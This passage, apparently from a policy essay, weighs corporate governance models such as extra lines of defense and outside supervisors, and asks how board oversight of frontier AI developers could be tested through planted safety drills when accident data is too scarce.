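Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of defense, consisting of external auditors and bank supervisors, who would regularly exchange information with internal audit. Supervisors would hear about weaknesses earlier, and internal auditors would have an ally whom management could not dismiss. However, a bank might come to treat its supervisor as one more layer of its own controls and take less care itself.

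In *Three Lines of Defense versus Five Lines of Assurance* (2016), Tim Leech and Lauren Hanlon counted the chief executive and other top executives as one line of assurance and the board as another. They wanted all five lines to concentrate on the risks to the company's most important objectives. This makes it harder for directors to see their role as just receiving other people's reports. The IIA accepted part of this argument in its 2020 footnote on the board.

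Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya reviewed the debate in 2018 and defended the original model. Schuett quotes their view that it is still "the most carefully articulated risk management system" anyone has developed. Davies ran the Financial Services Authority until 2003, the year of the report that probably first described the model, so he is well placed to judge it but not neutral. They also praise how clearly the model sets out responsibilities, which is not evidence that it prevents losses.

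Whether a new line gives the board information or power it lacked matters more than how many lines there are. By that standard, the fourth line is the more useful proposal for AI, because an outside supervisor could act for the public. Leech and Hanlon's extra lines consist of people who already work for the company, and a board that serves shareholders will still serve them when it is counted as a line. Governments have only begun to create outside supervisors, though the Future of Life Institute notes that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

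### What carries over to frontier AI

The evidence from banks and auditors mostly concerns losses common enough to study statistically. A catastrophic AI accident may be too rare for that. Suppose its yearly chance is 1% at a company with poor oversight and 0.5% at one with good oversight. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need a total of about 4,700 years of data from companies of each kind. With three companies of each kind, collecting that data would take more than 1,500 years.

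Nobody will be able to show from accident records whether board oversight makes frontier AI safer. Supporters and critics have to argue from smaller incidents and from whether directors' decisions change what managers do. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed releases is evidence that they do, but there is very little other evidence of this kind.

AI developers also move faster than banks. A bad loan usually takes months or years to turn into a loss, so a committee that meets quarterly can still act. At OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face came only weeks after the first warning, so the whole episode could easily have fallen between quarterly meetings. The bank studies are a better guide to slower decisions, such as how much risk to allow and whom to put in charge of it.

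The crisis of 2008 resembles an AI accident in one important way, because taxpayers and people who lost their jobs bore much of the losses. That makes the poor performance of shareholder-friendly boards the most relevant finding for AI. It suggests that better oversight on behalf of shareholders could leave the public no safer, or even less safe. The strongest evidence that oversight can reduce harm to outsiders is still the Gujarat experiment, in which factories cut their pollution after researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, without changing the factories' boards.

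Companies could learn much more about whether bad news reaches directors and what they do with it, which is the step between board structure and harm. NVIDIA already promises regular safety drills in its framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. A board could ask its internal auditors to plant realistic bad test results and record how many reach directors. In the earlier invented example, the board heard 51% of bad news through three managers and 85% with an independent second route. About 26 planted results under each arrangement would usually be enough to detect that difference, compared with thousands of years of accident data. The auditors would have to reveal each drill before anyone delayed a real release because of it, and run drills rarely enough that staff don't mistake real warnings for tests.
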